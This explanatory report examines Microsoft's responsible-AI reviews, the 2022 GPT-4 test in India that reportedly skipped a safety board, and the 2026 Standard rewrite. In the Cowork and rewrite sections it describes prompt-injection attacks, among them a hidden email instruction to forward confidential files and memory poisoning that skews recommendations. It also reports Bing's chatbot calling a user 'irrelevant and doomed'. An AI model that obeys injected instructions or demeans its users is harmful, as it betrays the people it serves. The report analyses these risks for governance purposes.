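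Microsoft's best-known refusal involved a California police department that wanted to run real-time facial recognition on body cameras and dash cams during patrols. Microsoft concluded in a sensitive use review that this was premature and turned down the deal. The company says the process also helped persuade it that facial recognition needed a public debate and new laws. It also says it had drawn a "red line" against this use as early as 2018.

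The training page describes a similar case in more detail. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around a facility. An employee reported all three uses, and the expert panel decided on each separately.

The panel would not support using the software in traffic stops. It thought neither the technology nor the wider system around it was mature enough to limit the harm when the software made a mistake. Microsoft cites research showing that AI is more likely to misidentify women and minorities, which could lead to wrongful arrests.

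The panel allowed a proof of concept for the prisons, with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system. The customer had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

Microsoft doesn't explain why the prison uses were acceptable. It objected to the traffic stops partly because they involved identifying people in uncontrolled environments, and a prison is much more controlled. But prisoners can't easily refuse a face scan, so the human rights trigger seems to apply at least as strongly to them.

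The training material doesn't include the agency's name or the date, so this may or may not be the California case. Microsoft "turned down" the California deal, whereas the customer in the training example decided not to pursue the traffic-stop use after Microsoft explained the problems. A reviewer could record the second outcome as a refusal, a withdrawal by the customer or a narrower approval.

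### Faces, emotions and synthetic voices

Microsoft has also used its responsible-AI process to change products it was already selling. Its Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real speaker. AT&T used it for a Bugs Bunny attraction in a store, and the insurer Progressive used it to let customers talk online with Flo, the character from its advertisements. Someone could also use it to impersonate a person without permission.

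After a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft kept the service but restricted who could use it and for what. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* lists several of the controls, including an application form with acceptable uses, a way to obtain the speaker's consent, and technical measures to ensure the speaker takes part in creating the voice. Customers may not use the service to impersonate political figures in a way that could mislead the public.

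In 2022, Microsoft announced similar controls for facial recognition. After a transition period, it would sell the service only for uses it had approved in advance, and only to partners and "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team. Government agencies must meet strict criteria to get access.

Microsoft retired the Azure Face features for emotions, age and gender, along with those that detected smiles, hair and makeup. Its reasons for dropping emotion recognition included privacy and doubts about the science. The company ended open-ended access to the technology through Azure Face but did not rule it out altogether. It decided to examine any other system that claims to infer emotions, whether or not the system analyzes faces.

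It makes sense to treat the two technologies differently because they pose different problems. Synthetic voices are dangerous largely because they work so well, so it helps to control who can use them. Vetting customers would do little to fix emotion recognition if facial expressions don't reliably reveal what people feel, because even honest customers would get unreliable results.

A weakness of controlled access is that Microsoft relies on customers to describe their plans truthfully. It may later ask them to confirm that the information is still accurate, but a customer who lied on the application could lie again.

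### How many cases, and how many refusals

Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The 2024 report has figures for 2023, but the Sensitive Uses section of the 2025 report has no total for 2024. Subtracting the known figures gives an estimate for the missing period.

Microsoft reported over 200 reviews between July 2019 and January 2021. IT World Canada's *Microsoft details five ways to govern AI in new report* gives a total of roughly 600 by May 2023, when Microsoft published *Governing AI*.

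| Period | Cases | Approximate yearly rate | Type of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | Over 200 | 130 | Not given |
| January 2021 to May 2023 | About 400, by subtraction | 170 | Not given |
| 2023 | 300 | 300 | Nearly 70% generative AI |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550, by subtraction | 370 | 77% generative AI in 2024 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | 450 | More than 30% agents or autonomy |

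The second and third periods overlap by a few months. The estimate for 2024 and early 2025 assumes that the total of 900 in the 2024 report runs to the end of 2023. If that total also includes the first months of 2024, the yearly rate after that was higher than estimated. In the last column, the 2026 figure of 30% is for a narrower category than the earlier 77%, so the two figures don't show a fall.

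Even so, the caseload is clearly growing. The team now handles almost nine cases a week, about 50% more than in 2023. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, so the Sensitive Use process is the smaller of its two main pre-release checks.

In the most recent figures, nearly 30% of cases, or roughly 135, were custom systems for particular customers. Of these, about 28 were in healthcare and life sciences and about 13 were in financial services. Across all projects in 2024, health and life sciences produced more cases than any other field. Cases from scientific research were also growing, and reviews in that area typically begin with a detailed analysis of how someone could misuse the results.

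Microsoft doesn't make it entirely clear what it is counting. It refers to "reviews", "cases" and "submissions", and in the 2026 report it uses all three for the figure of 450. These may not be the same, since the Sensitive Uses team first has to confirm that a submission meets the criteria. A submission dismissed after a quick look would presumably count as much as a difficult case that went to the company's leadership.

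In their accounts of the program, the three annual reports don't include the number of projects that Microsoft refused, that teams abandoned during review or had to redesign, or that went to the Panel. Microsoft has refused some. Biometric Update quotes a 2023 Microsoft statement that the company declined to build and deploy certain applications because they "were not sufficiently aligned" with its Standard and principles. But the example Microsoft gave was the California police deal, which it seems to have declined in 2018, so the 1,900 cases since 2019 probably don't include it.

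Without these numbers, people outside Microsoft can use the growing caseload to judge how much work the reviewers do, but not how strict they are or how many projects they have refused. A refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that reviewers approve almost anything or that teams have learned not to propose bad ideas. It would be more useful if Microsoft also published the number of projects that changed significantly in review and a few anonymized examples of refusals. Its training example about the police and prisons already provides a template for such examples.

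The published case studies can't fill the gap because the products they cover all reached customers: Copilot for Security, Copilot Voice, Smart Impression, and the two whose Sensitive Use reviews Microsoft describes in its 2026 report, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health.

### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks. It works inside Microsoft 365, the company's office software. If a user asked it to arrange a meeting, it could check calendars, schedule the meeting and email the participants. This section relies only on Microsoft's own account of the Cowork review, which the company wrote to illustrate how well its process works.

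Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its "agentic capabilities". As with Copilot Voice, Microsoft doesn't link these capabilities to any of the three triggers. An agent that can read a company's email could meet the first, for example if a manager used it to decide whom to promote.

The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team and identified several risks:

- Jailbreaks, in which a user tries to trick the system into ignoring its safety limits.
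- Cross-prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. An email could contain text telling Cowork to forward confidential files, for example.
- Harmful content.
- Problems with accuracy and robustness.

The product team then ran custom tests of whether Cowork avoided harmful outputs, resisted both types of attack, stuck to its task and based its work on relevant content. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance, but doesn't give the baseline for that comparison, the number of attacks that succeeded or the result required for release.

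The safeguards are more specific. Cowork can only use data and functions that the user already has permission to use. It flags suspected injection attempts and labels its outputs so that recipients know AI helped produce them. Guardrails also block requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. In the 2024 report, Microsoft similarly warned that a workplace benefits chatbot shouldn't answer questions about employees' performance, because it might make something up. Microsoft doesn't say whether the earlier cases influenced the rule for Cowork, though precedents are meant to inform later decisions in this way.

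The most important safeguard is probably that the user must explicitly approve any action that sends or modifies content, unless the original instructions already gave permission. If the user says "reply to all the suppliers who wrote today", Cowork may already have permission to send the emails, and one supplier's message could contain a prompt injection. The approval step would then offer less protection when the agent is reading untrusted text. Microsoft's account doesn't explain how specific the original permission has to be.

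Limiting Cowork to the user's own permissions also protects a company better if its employees can open only the files they need. In a company where everyone can open almost everything, a successful attack on one person's agent could reach almost everything too.

Microsoft released Cowork in stages, first through an early-access program called Frontier in late March 2026 and then generally in June. The company says this limited the number of people exposed while the team collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked as intended. It also published an application card, which explains Cowork's capabilities, intended uses and limits. In its account, Microsoft doesn't report any problems found during those months or any resulting changes.

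### Copilot Health

Microsoft says people ask its consumer products over 50 million health questions a day. Copilot Health is a separate space within its Copilot chatbot for these questions, where users can also add their health records and data from wearable devices.

Microsoft attributes the review to the sensitive nature of health information. The injury trigger would also apply, because someone who gets bad advice might not see a doctor in time. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI focused on the risks that answers might not come from credible sources and that the chatbot might answer without knowing enough about the user.

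Microsoft illustrates the second risk with a user who asks about mild calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. An answer about strained muscles could be accurate in general but dangerous for this person, since calf pain after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot. A test that only checked answers against medical facts could easily miss this type of mistake.

Clinical and safety experts helped design large-scale automated tests of whether responses were safe, accurate and helpful. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated the product for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Red teamers looked for unusual cases and ways it could fail.

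To address unreliable sources, the team adopted a National Academy of Medicine framework for judging the credibility of health information. Copilot Health also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To address missing context, the team designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, about details such as how severe a symptom is or how long it has lasted.

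These safeguards match the risks closely, and the testing involved far more outside expertise than Microsoft describes for Cowork. But Microsoft again reports no results. It doesn't say how often the clinicians found an answer unsafe, whether the follow-up questions would have uncovered the long-haul flight, or what error rate the reviewers would accept.

The central review's contribution is also hard to identify. Microsoft says the safeguards in the Smart Impression case were there to meet requirements from the Sensitive Uses team. But for Copilot Health and Cowork, it credits the product teams with the safeguards and lists no conditions set by the Office of Responsible AI. A health team with clinical advisers might well have chosen credible sources and follow-up questions without a review.

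In May 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over. It chose this group because its earlier user research had involved similar people. Microsoft planned to gather more feedback and improve the product during the phased rollout, but its account of the rollout doesn't include a safety target that the product must meet before more people can use it.

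## The GPT-4 test in India that skipped the safety board

In 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint board to review such models before they reached the public, but according to later reporting, Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Microsoft's Sensitive Use process relies on employees to report projects that need review, and the joint board seems to have had a similar weakness.

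### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so either company could be the first to give the public access to a new model. A joint board could, in principle, cover releases by either company.

Microsoft (2023) described this Deployment Safety Board in an October 2023 response to the UK government for the AI Safety Summit. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" presumably covers building the model into a product such as Bing. The review included "model capability discovery", which means finding out what the model can do. The companies had set up the process in 2021, which Microsoft noted was well before any law or outside commitment required it.

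Microsoft also said it had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. This may well be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test began and before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. But readers at the time would probably have assumed that the review came before members of the public used the model.

The word "release" is also open to interpretation. A product team might see a trial in one country as a step before release and conclude that the review could wait. For the people in the trial, there is little difference, because they get the model's answers either way. In India, they reportedly didn't know which model they were using.

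### Complaints on a Microsoft forum

Users in India were having problems with the chatbot, code-named Sydney, by late November 2022, according to Al-Sibai in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the evidence after Bing's public launch.

Semafor described some of the complaints in February 2023. One user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her she was wasting her time. Another wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The forum's customer service representative didn't seem to know about the test and asked whether the post was about "a Bing issue".

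Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, hadn't heard about these complaints either. After the public launch, he wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

A few forum posts aren't enough to establish how often the chatbot behaved like this, and Parakhin's team may have been looking at a large volume of ordinary feedback. But the 2022 Standard, already public by then, set nine requirements on monitoring, feedback and evaluation for every AI system. Users had posted complaints on the company's own site, and the executive in charge still believed there were none.

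### The public launch

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 as a search engine that could summarize results and chat with users. It ran on several technologies, including GPT-4.

The chatbot soon produced the same kind of hostile and strange replies as it had in India. It told reporters at Digital Trends that it wanted to be human. Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney. Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that both companies were trying to reassure the public by February 18. Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, because long conversations tended to confuse the model.

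Microsoft did not accept that it had been careless. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together and built custom ways to measure them. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, defended public testing on principle: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes this remark in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* as an example of an approach it considers reckless.

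Mehdi has a point. Testers inside a company are unlikely to try everything that millions of strangers will, and a small trial can reveal problems while few people are exposed to them. But Microsoft had already run a trial with real users, and it had produced warnings of roughly the right kind, which someone needed to read before the wider launch.

OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft about building an early version of the model into Bing because it could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. That warning concerned the Bing integration in general. OpenAI's reported advice against the Indian test, which came to light later, may have been part of the same discussions or a separate objection.

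Microsoft could also draw on its own experience with another chatbot, which it took off Twitter in less than 24 hours in 2016 after the bot began using racist language.

### What Microsoft said about the model

It took much longer to establish which model the Indian users had been talking to. In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020".

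The statement covers only the start of the testing, two years before the complaints, so it doesn't rule out that the chatbot was using GPT-4 by late 2022. Microsoft could have started with an older model and switched later.

In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published a letter about the company's safety culture. One of the organizers, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told The New York Times that some staff suspected Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before it had been properly tested. Microsoft explicitly denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Bing claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article and predicted that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed.

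Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the test in an April 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 and bypassed the joint safety board against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam also identifies Frank Shaw as the Microsoft spokesman who had told The New York Times that the test did not involve GPT-4.

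Microsoft referred to "earlier models" in 2023 and denied using GPT-4 in the India test when the Times asked in 2024. It later confirmed that it had used GPT-4. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker investigation, but reports differ, and the exact date remains uncertain.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed only that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft bypassed the board. That claim is well sourced and fits what Kokotajlo said two years earlier, but Microsoft's confirmation of the test is not an admission that it broke a rule.

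### What OpenAI's directors heard

Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the Deployment Safety Board. She learned about the Indian test informally after a directors' meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

Madhyamam writes that nobody told OpenAI's "leadership" about the test at the time. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless "leadership" means the directors. The most plausible reading is that some people at OpenAI knew what Microsoft was planning but the directors did not.

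McCauley spoke about the wider problem in 2026, in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. She thought OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed.

In the same lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a later case in which Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

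David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was responding to the facts as Musk's lawyer presented them and was not vouching for their accuracy.

OpenAI won the case when the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a safety review.

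### How a release can get around a board

The Deployment Safety Board had thresholds, a defined scope and the backing of two large companies, but these couldn't prevent a release if Microsoft could connect GPT-4 to Bing without asking the board. OpenAI reportedly objected to the test and Microsoft ran it anyway, so Microsoft must have been technically able to release the model without OpenAI's agreement. Microsoft presumably had a working copy of the model and controlled the servers that delivered its answers.

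A company can make a review much harder to skip by building it into the release software. Suppose the system that ran Bing had blocked outside users' questions from reaching a new model until the board's approval was on record. An engineer who wanted to start the Indian test would have needed either that approval or someone senior enough to override the check, and the system would have logged the override with a name and date. The board might still have been overruled, but it would have known about the test.

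This would also help with the kind of episode Murati described. Software would check for the lawyers' approval of an exception instead of accepting an executive's word for it, as a colleague might. An executive with enough authority could still order someone to switch the check off.

The harder problem is deciding when the check applies. If Microsoft did replace an older model with GPT-4 in a chatbot it was already testing, the product's name and the page users visited might not have changed. A check required only for new products would have missed the switch. The check would need to apply to each new model, including those in experiments, and someone would have to make sure engineers couldn't avoid it by labeling a model as a minor update.

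A strict lock slows down urgent repairs, and a board that must approve every small experiment may start to approve them without looking. Small tests with real users are also one of the better ways to find problems, as Mehdi argued. But a board could allow such tests on lighter terms. For the Indian test, it might have capped the number of users, told them they were trying an unreleased model, and made one person responsible for reading the complaints. These conditions would have been easy for Microsoft to meet, and having someone read the complaints might have spared it some embarrassment in February.

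Microsoft's position was also awkward because it was both a partner in the board and the company whose release needed checking. A joint board can work under these conditions if each partner can block the other, but its role is closer to advisory if one can proceed over the other's objection.

### Consequences

The incident seems to have had few consequences for the people involved. Hilton's description suggests that OpenAI took no action over it, and Madhyamam mentions no penalty for Microsoft and no change to the board's procedures. Microsoft launched the chatbot in many more countries within months. Microsoft's 2025 transparency report has a chapter on the company's release checks for generative AI, but it is unclear whether the Indian test had anything to do with them.

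After the Bing launch, the AI ethics consultant Reid Blackman argued that it was hopeless to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that no law required, and that only new laws would work. The Indian test is decent evidence for the first claim, since the joint board was voluntary and Microsoft was in a hurry to bring a chatbot to market. A law would not automatically solve the problem, because a regulator also can't review a model it doesn't know about. But a law could make it an offense to release a model without review or to give false answers about it afterward. When Microsoft wrongly told a newspaper that it hadn't used GPT-4, the main consequence was that it had to correct the statement.

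## Microsoft's 2026 rewrite for models, platforms and agents

Microsoft may have put GPT-4 into a chatbot that people in India were already using. The 2022 Standard didn't list a new model as a reason to update an Impact Assessment, although a new model could change a chatbot's behavior far more than a new use would.

By 2026, an AI product might combine several models with search tools, company files and a memory of earlier conversations, and a team could change any of these separately. Microsoft rewrote the Standard to deal with such products and described the new version in early September 2026.

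### One model, one use

Microsoft says that teams used to judge risk mainly from a single model, its training data and a defined use. The hospital bed predictor suits this approach because it does one job and should treat the same patient record the same way until someone retrains it.

The risk from an agent depends much more on how people connect its parts. Microsoft points out that the risk of a given permission can vary from low to high depending on context. Permission to send email, for example, becomes riskier once an agent has read a message containing a prompt injection. A team might miss this risk if it assessed the model, the email tool and the inbox separately.

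Memory can also delay the harm. Microsoft's researchers identified an attack they call "AI recommendation poisoning", in which someone hides instructions in the link behind a "summarize with AI" button. When a user clicks the button, the assistant may store an instruction to favor a certain company's products from then on. The team would probably have tested the assistant with an empty memory before release, and the next yearly update could be months away.

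### Interim rules, 2023 to 2025

Microsoft added to its rules before the full rewrite. In 2023, it introduced a set of requirements for generative AI, based on the 2022 Standard. In 2024 and 2025, it issued guidance on systems that handle several types of media, persistent memory, increasingly autonomous agents, and "computer use" agents, which operate a computer much as a person would. It published its frontier framework in February 2025.

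Some of this material came from the central reviews. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) states that the Sensitive Uses team drew on its cases and on researchers' advice to give early guidance on new risks, which led to new internal policies. Microsoft also built a workflow tool to gather the Standard's requirements in one place.

Teams probably welcomed the tool, because one building an agent with memory in mid-2025 might have needed to consult the 2022 Standard, the generative AI requirements and at least two sets of guidance. It may also have had to work out which parts were binding, since Microsoft calls the 2023 additions "requirements" and the later ones "guidance".

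It made sense to add rules this way, because teams could get advice on agents quickly, without waiting for a full redraft. But the public text became less and less complete. Someone who read the 2022 Standard in 2025 saw only some of the rules and couldn't tell how many were missing.

### Two chapters and three layers

The new Standard separates Microsoft's work as a developer from its work as a deployer, and divides the developer rules by type of technology.

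| Part of the Standard | What it covers | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer Chapter: models | Models that Microsoft builds or modifies | MAI-Image-2, which generates images from text |
| Developer Chapter: platform services | Services on which customers and other teams build | Foundry Agent Service, for building agents |
| Developer Chapter: applications | Finished products and features, including custom systems for customers | Copilot Cowork |
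| Deployer Chapter | Other companies' AI applications, for Microsoft's staff or for the public through its websites and products | None |

Microsoft treats agentic abilities as something that a model, platform or application can have, rather than as a separate layer, so that it won't have to redraw the categories each time agents appear somewhere new.

Each layer has core requirements, which always apply. The first is to "know" the technology by working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra assessment. If they do, the team must also follow scenario requirements, such as those for frontier models, agents or sensitive conversations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that some of the strictest measures apply to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities.

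A team can fall under several sets of scenario requirements at once. Copilot Cowork would presumably have to meet the core application requirements and those for agents. If Microsoft turned it into a conversational companion that remembered details of its users' private lives, the rules for sensitive conversations should also apply.

Microsoft can change one set of scenario requirements without revising the whole Standard. In 2025, it started an Emerging Technologies program to study abilities, such as memory, that its formal policies might not yet cover. The program gives teams early guidance, which can later become a requirement. In principle, this works much better than a stack of separate memos.

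Microsoft hasn't published the agent requirements, but it describes some related security practices. Teams look for ways an agent could misuse a tool, gain permissions it shouldn't have, act on a corrupted memory or interfere with another agent. Over 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods. The related security rules also cover agents' identities, access controls, logging and reliable ways to shut an agent down. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as a move from a single review before release to continuous oversight.

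The new Deployer Chapter covers Microsoft's use of other companies' AI applications. Before using one, a team reads the developer's documentation and checks whether the use is sensitive or restricted. It then assesses the risks of its own planned use, puts safeguards in place, and records any remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. The team also needs an incident plan and must tell users about the application's limits. Operators should be able to override or halt the application.

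Requiring teams to record their reasons for going ahead is good because someone has to defend the decision in writing. It is hard to judge how well the chapter works, though, because it currently applies only to other companies' applications, and all four deployments that Microsoft describes in that part of its report involve its own products, such as GitHub Copilot. The teams behind one of the four, the Ask Microsoft web agent, have a firm rule to halt deployment if it misses their quality bar, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the Standard requires this or the teams chose to do it.

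The Developer Chapter would presumably cover Bing, the product in the India test, because Bing is Microsoft's own application, even with an OpenAI model inside. But Microsoft's outline doesn't explain whether a team needs another review when it puts a new model in an existing application.

### The Sensitive Interactions Policy

Microsoft briefly describes one set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy. It covers interactions with open-ended conversation, memory and personalization across sessions. Teams must use techniques to prevent humanlike behavior and set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". Young people get stronger safeguards.

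People bring personal matters to these products. Microsoft's researchers analyzed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from 2025 and found that philosophical questions became more common late at night. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) reported the findings and warned that chatbots weren't designed for emotional support and have sometimes reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm.

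Goal T3 of the 2022 Standard addressed a simpler problem: that people should know when they are dealing with AI. Someone can know that a chatbot is software and still come to depend on it, so the new policy fills a gap.

The policy also shows why scenario requirements are useful for general-purpose products. A team can tell from the design that its assistant holds open-ended conversations and remembers people, so it doesn't have to predict that people will treat the assistant as a friend.

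It is unclear whether a product needs all three features to fall under the policy. If it does, the policy might not cover a chatbot with no memory between sessions, even though it could still tell someone that it wanted to be human, as Bing's chatbot did in 2023.

Microsoft also does not define humanlike behavior, though its public design guidance gives some idea of what the term might mean. In it, Microsoft tells designers not to suggest that an AI system has emotions, consciousness or social bonds, and to use the first person only for functional, factual statements. That standard would allow "I found three files" but not "I missed you." "I'm sorry you're going through this" is harder to classify. Banning it might reduce attachment, but a cold reply could drive away a person in distress before they see the number for a crisis line.

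The safeguards for consumer products include instructions to the model, filters, fixed responses to talk of suicide, age limits and parental controls. Microsoft belongs to an industry task force that is still discussing how to define risks such as dependency and measure the effect of safeguards, so a team could follow the policy and have no reliable way to tell whether it had worked.

Teenagers may also have different worries. Microsoft and the online safety group Cyberlite held workshops with 131 students aged 12 to 18 in India and Singapore. Losing the ability to think critically was a top concern, and 40% feared that dependency on AI would make them "stop thinking for themselves". Even a homework assistant with no personality could have that effect, and the published description of the policy doesn't cover it.

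### From a few questions to a list of requirements

In 2022, teams decided which of the Standard's goals applied. Now an employee answers "a small set of fact-based questions", and software sends the team the requirements that match its product's risk level.

Microsoft hasn't published the questions, but one might be whether a product keeps information about users between sessions. An engineer can answer that without any training in responsible AI. Deciding whether a product could cause psychological injury takes judgment, and a team trying to meet a launch date has a reason to say no.

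Routing has weaknesses of its own:

- A wrong answer at the start can give a team a shorter list of requirements, and nobody on the team may realize that anything is missing.
- The questions can only catch features that their writers thought of.
- Answers go out of date. If a team adds memory to a meeting summarizer a year after launch, someone has to answer the questions again.

Microsoft has introduced quality checks to make sure that each assessment suits the product. It doesn't say who carries them out or how many answers they cover. Readers could best judge how reliable the first answers are if Microsoft published how often a check moves a product onto a stricter list.

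From July 2025 to June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review, or about ten every working day. Microsoft says in one place that it "assessed" these releases, but in another that teams "submitted" them for expert guidance. It says on one page that 30% of the releases involved agents, but elsewhere gives a similar percentage for the much smaller group of Sensitive Use cases. It doesn't report how many releases the reviewers delayed or rejected.

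At that pace, most reviews can't have involved much hands-on testing by central experts. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Even if some covered several products, most of the 2,500 releases probably didn't get one. Central teams also run automated measurements for generative AI, but product teams do much of the work, so the accuracy of their first answers matters a great deal.

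### Champions, vice presidents and the board

Responsibility for the Standard runs through several levels of the company:

1. Champions in the product groups help teams apply the Standard from day to day.
2. Division-level leaders put policy changes into practice.
3. Corporate vice presidents from every area of the business, including engineering and sales, sit on the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and they hold oversight meetings every quarter.
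4. Responsible-AI leaders regularly report to a committee of the board of directors that deals with environmental, social and public policy.

The Council's members run the divisions that have to follow the rules, so they can order their staff to carry out its decisions. They also answer for the sales and launch dates that a strict decision would hurt. Teams submit around 600 generative AI releases in an average quarter, far too many for the Council to review individually. It can set policy and perhaps settle a few disputes, but staff below it almost certainly make the practical decisions.

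In its account, Microsoft doesn't say whether the Council can block a product or has ever done so. The board committee gets "visibility into progress", which is useful but doesn't by itself give the committee power to make decisions.

Employees can bypass this chain. Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, and 99% of staff have completed a business conduct course that prominently features responsible AI. If the Indian test happened today, someone on the Bing team would at least have a way to report it.

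### MAI-Image-2, from training data to Bing

Microsoft's account of its image generators is the most detailed example of how safeguards accumulate across the layers. MAI-Image-1 came out in fall 2025 and MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. The development teams for both focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety.

The teams first filtered material such as explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery out of the training data, so that the models would be less likely to learn to produce it.

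The team then tested the models and found that, without outside filters, Image-1 could produce some harmful pictures, especially when testers used coded messages or unusual phrasing. They turned on filters for prompts and images, tested the system on internal and public collections of difficult prompts, and added detectors for the cases that got through.

One subtle problem was that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce children even though the user hadn't mentioned any. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. This is sensible when a missed case could be much worse than a false alarm.

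Image-2 inherited these safeguards. The team built a new automated testing platform for it and checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand. Reviewers flagged very few as potentially harmful, and all of those were ambiguous, such as an image of a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. Microsoft rated the model's risk as low.

If none of 2,000 images is clearly unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, or around 1,500 in a million images (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size). This estimate assumes that the sample resembled what the public would ask for, and determined attackers would ask for worse. The automated tests presumably covered far more images, but Microsoft doesn't publish their results.

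The next layer was Foundry, the platform customers can use to build the model into their own products. A central evaluation led to more filters there, with stricter ones for images of children. In Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's own application, the team added instructions that steer the model when a request looks risky, and automated "judges" that check each finished picture. Users also got guidance on reporting harmful content.

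Layers are useful because a prompt that gets past one filter may still be caught by the next. But they protect people unevenly. A customer that builds an app on Foundry gets the platform's filters but would presumably have to create its own version of the steering Microsoft added for Bing.

Microsoft's account of the case doesn't mention stereotyping. Goal F3 of the 2022 Standard covered this risk in systems that depict people, such as image generators. If a generator nearly always produced a man when asked for a picture of a surgeon, the safeguards in the case study might not detect it. Microsoft does list "fair representation of people" among its internal tests, so the team may well have checked for stereotyping, but readers can't tell whether the new Standard required that check.

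### Over 11,000 reports

Microsoft's security response center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft breaks these cases down by type, and some of its smaller categories are combined here.

| Type of case | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability, not a safety harm, or impossible to reproduce | 39.9% |
| Information disclosure | 21.3% |
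| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Someone gained extra access or ran their own code | 10.6% |
| Spoofing | 7.8% |
| Other | 7.4% |

About two in five cases were therefore not confirmed problems of the kind Microsoft was looking for. "AI-derived harm" made up 13%, or around 80 cases.

The figures are good evidence that people are reporting problems and that someone sorts through the reports. They also show what attackers and researchers are focusing on. For example, Microsoft saw notable growth in reports of prompt injection against coding agents and a rise in attacks hidden in audio, images and QR codes. It says it adjusted its safeguards based on what it learned from these cases.

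These figures are a poor measure of how safe the products are. The security center also handles ordinary software bugs, and Microsoft doesn't make clear whether all 11,000 submissions were about AI. It also doesn't give the number of people affected, the products involved or the time it took to fix each problem. In an endnote, it describes the data as "inherently noisy" and advises readers to treat the chart as "directional rather than precise". A rise next year could result from worse products, more users or more researchers looking for bugs.

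The channel also works better for reporting some kinds of harm than others. A security researcher who extracts a confidential file knows where to send a report, but a job applicant whom an AI tool ranked unfairly probably doesn't know that anything went wrong.

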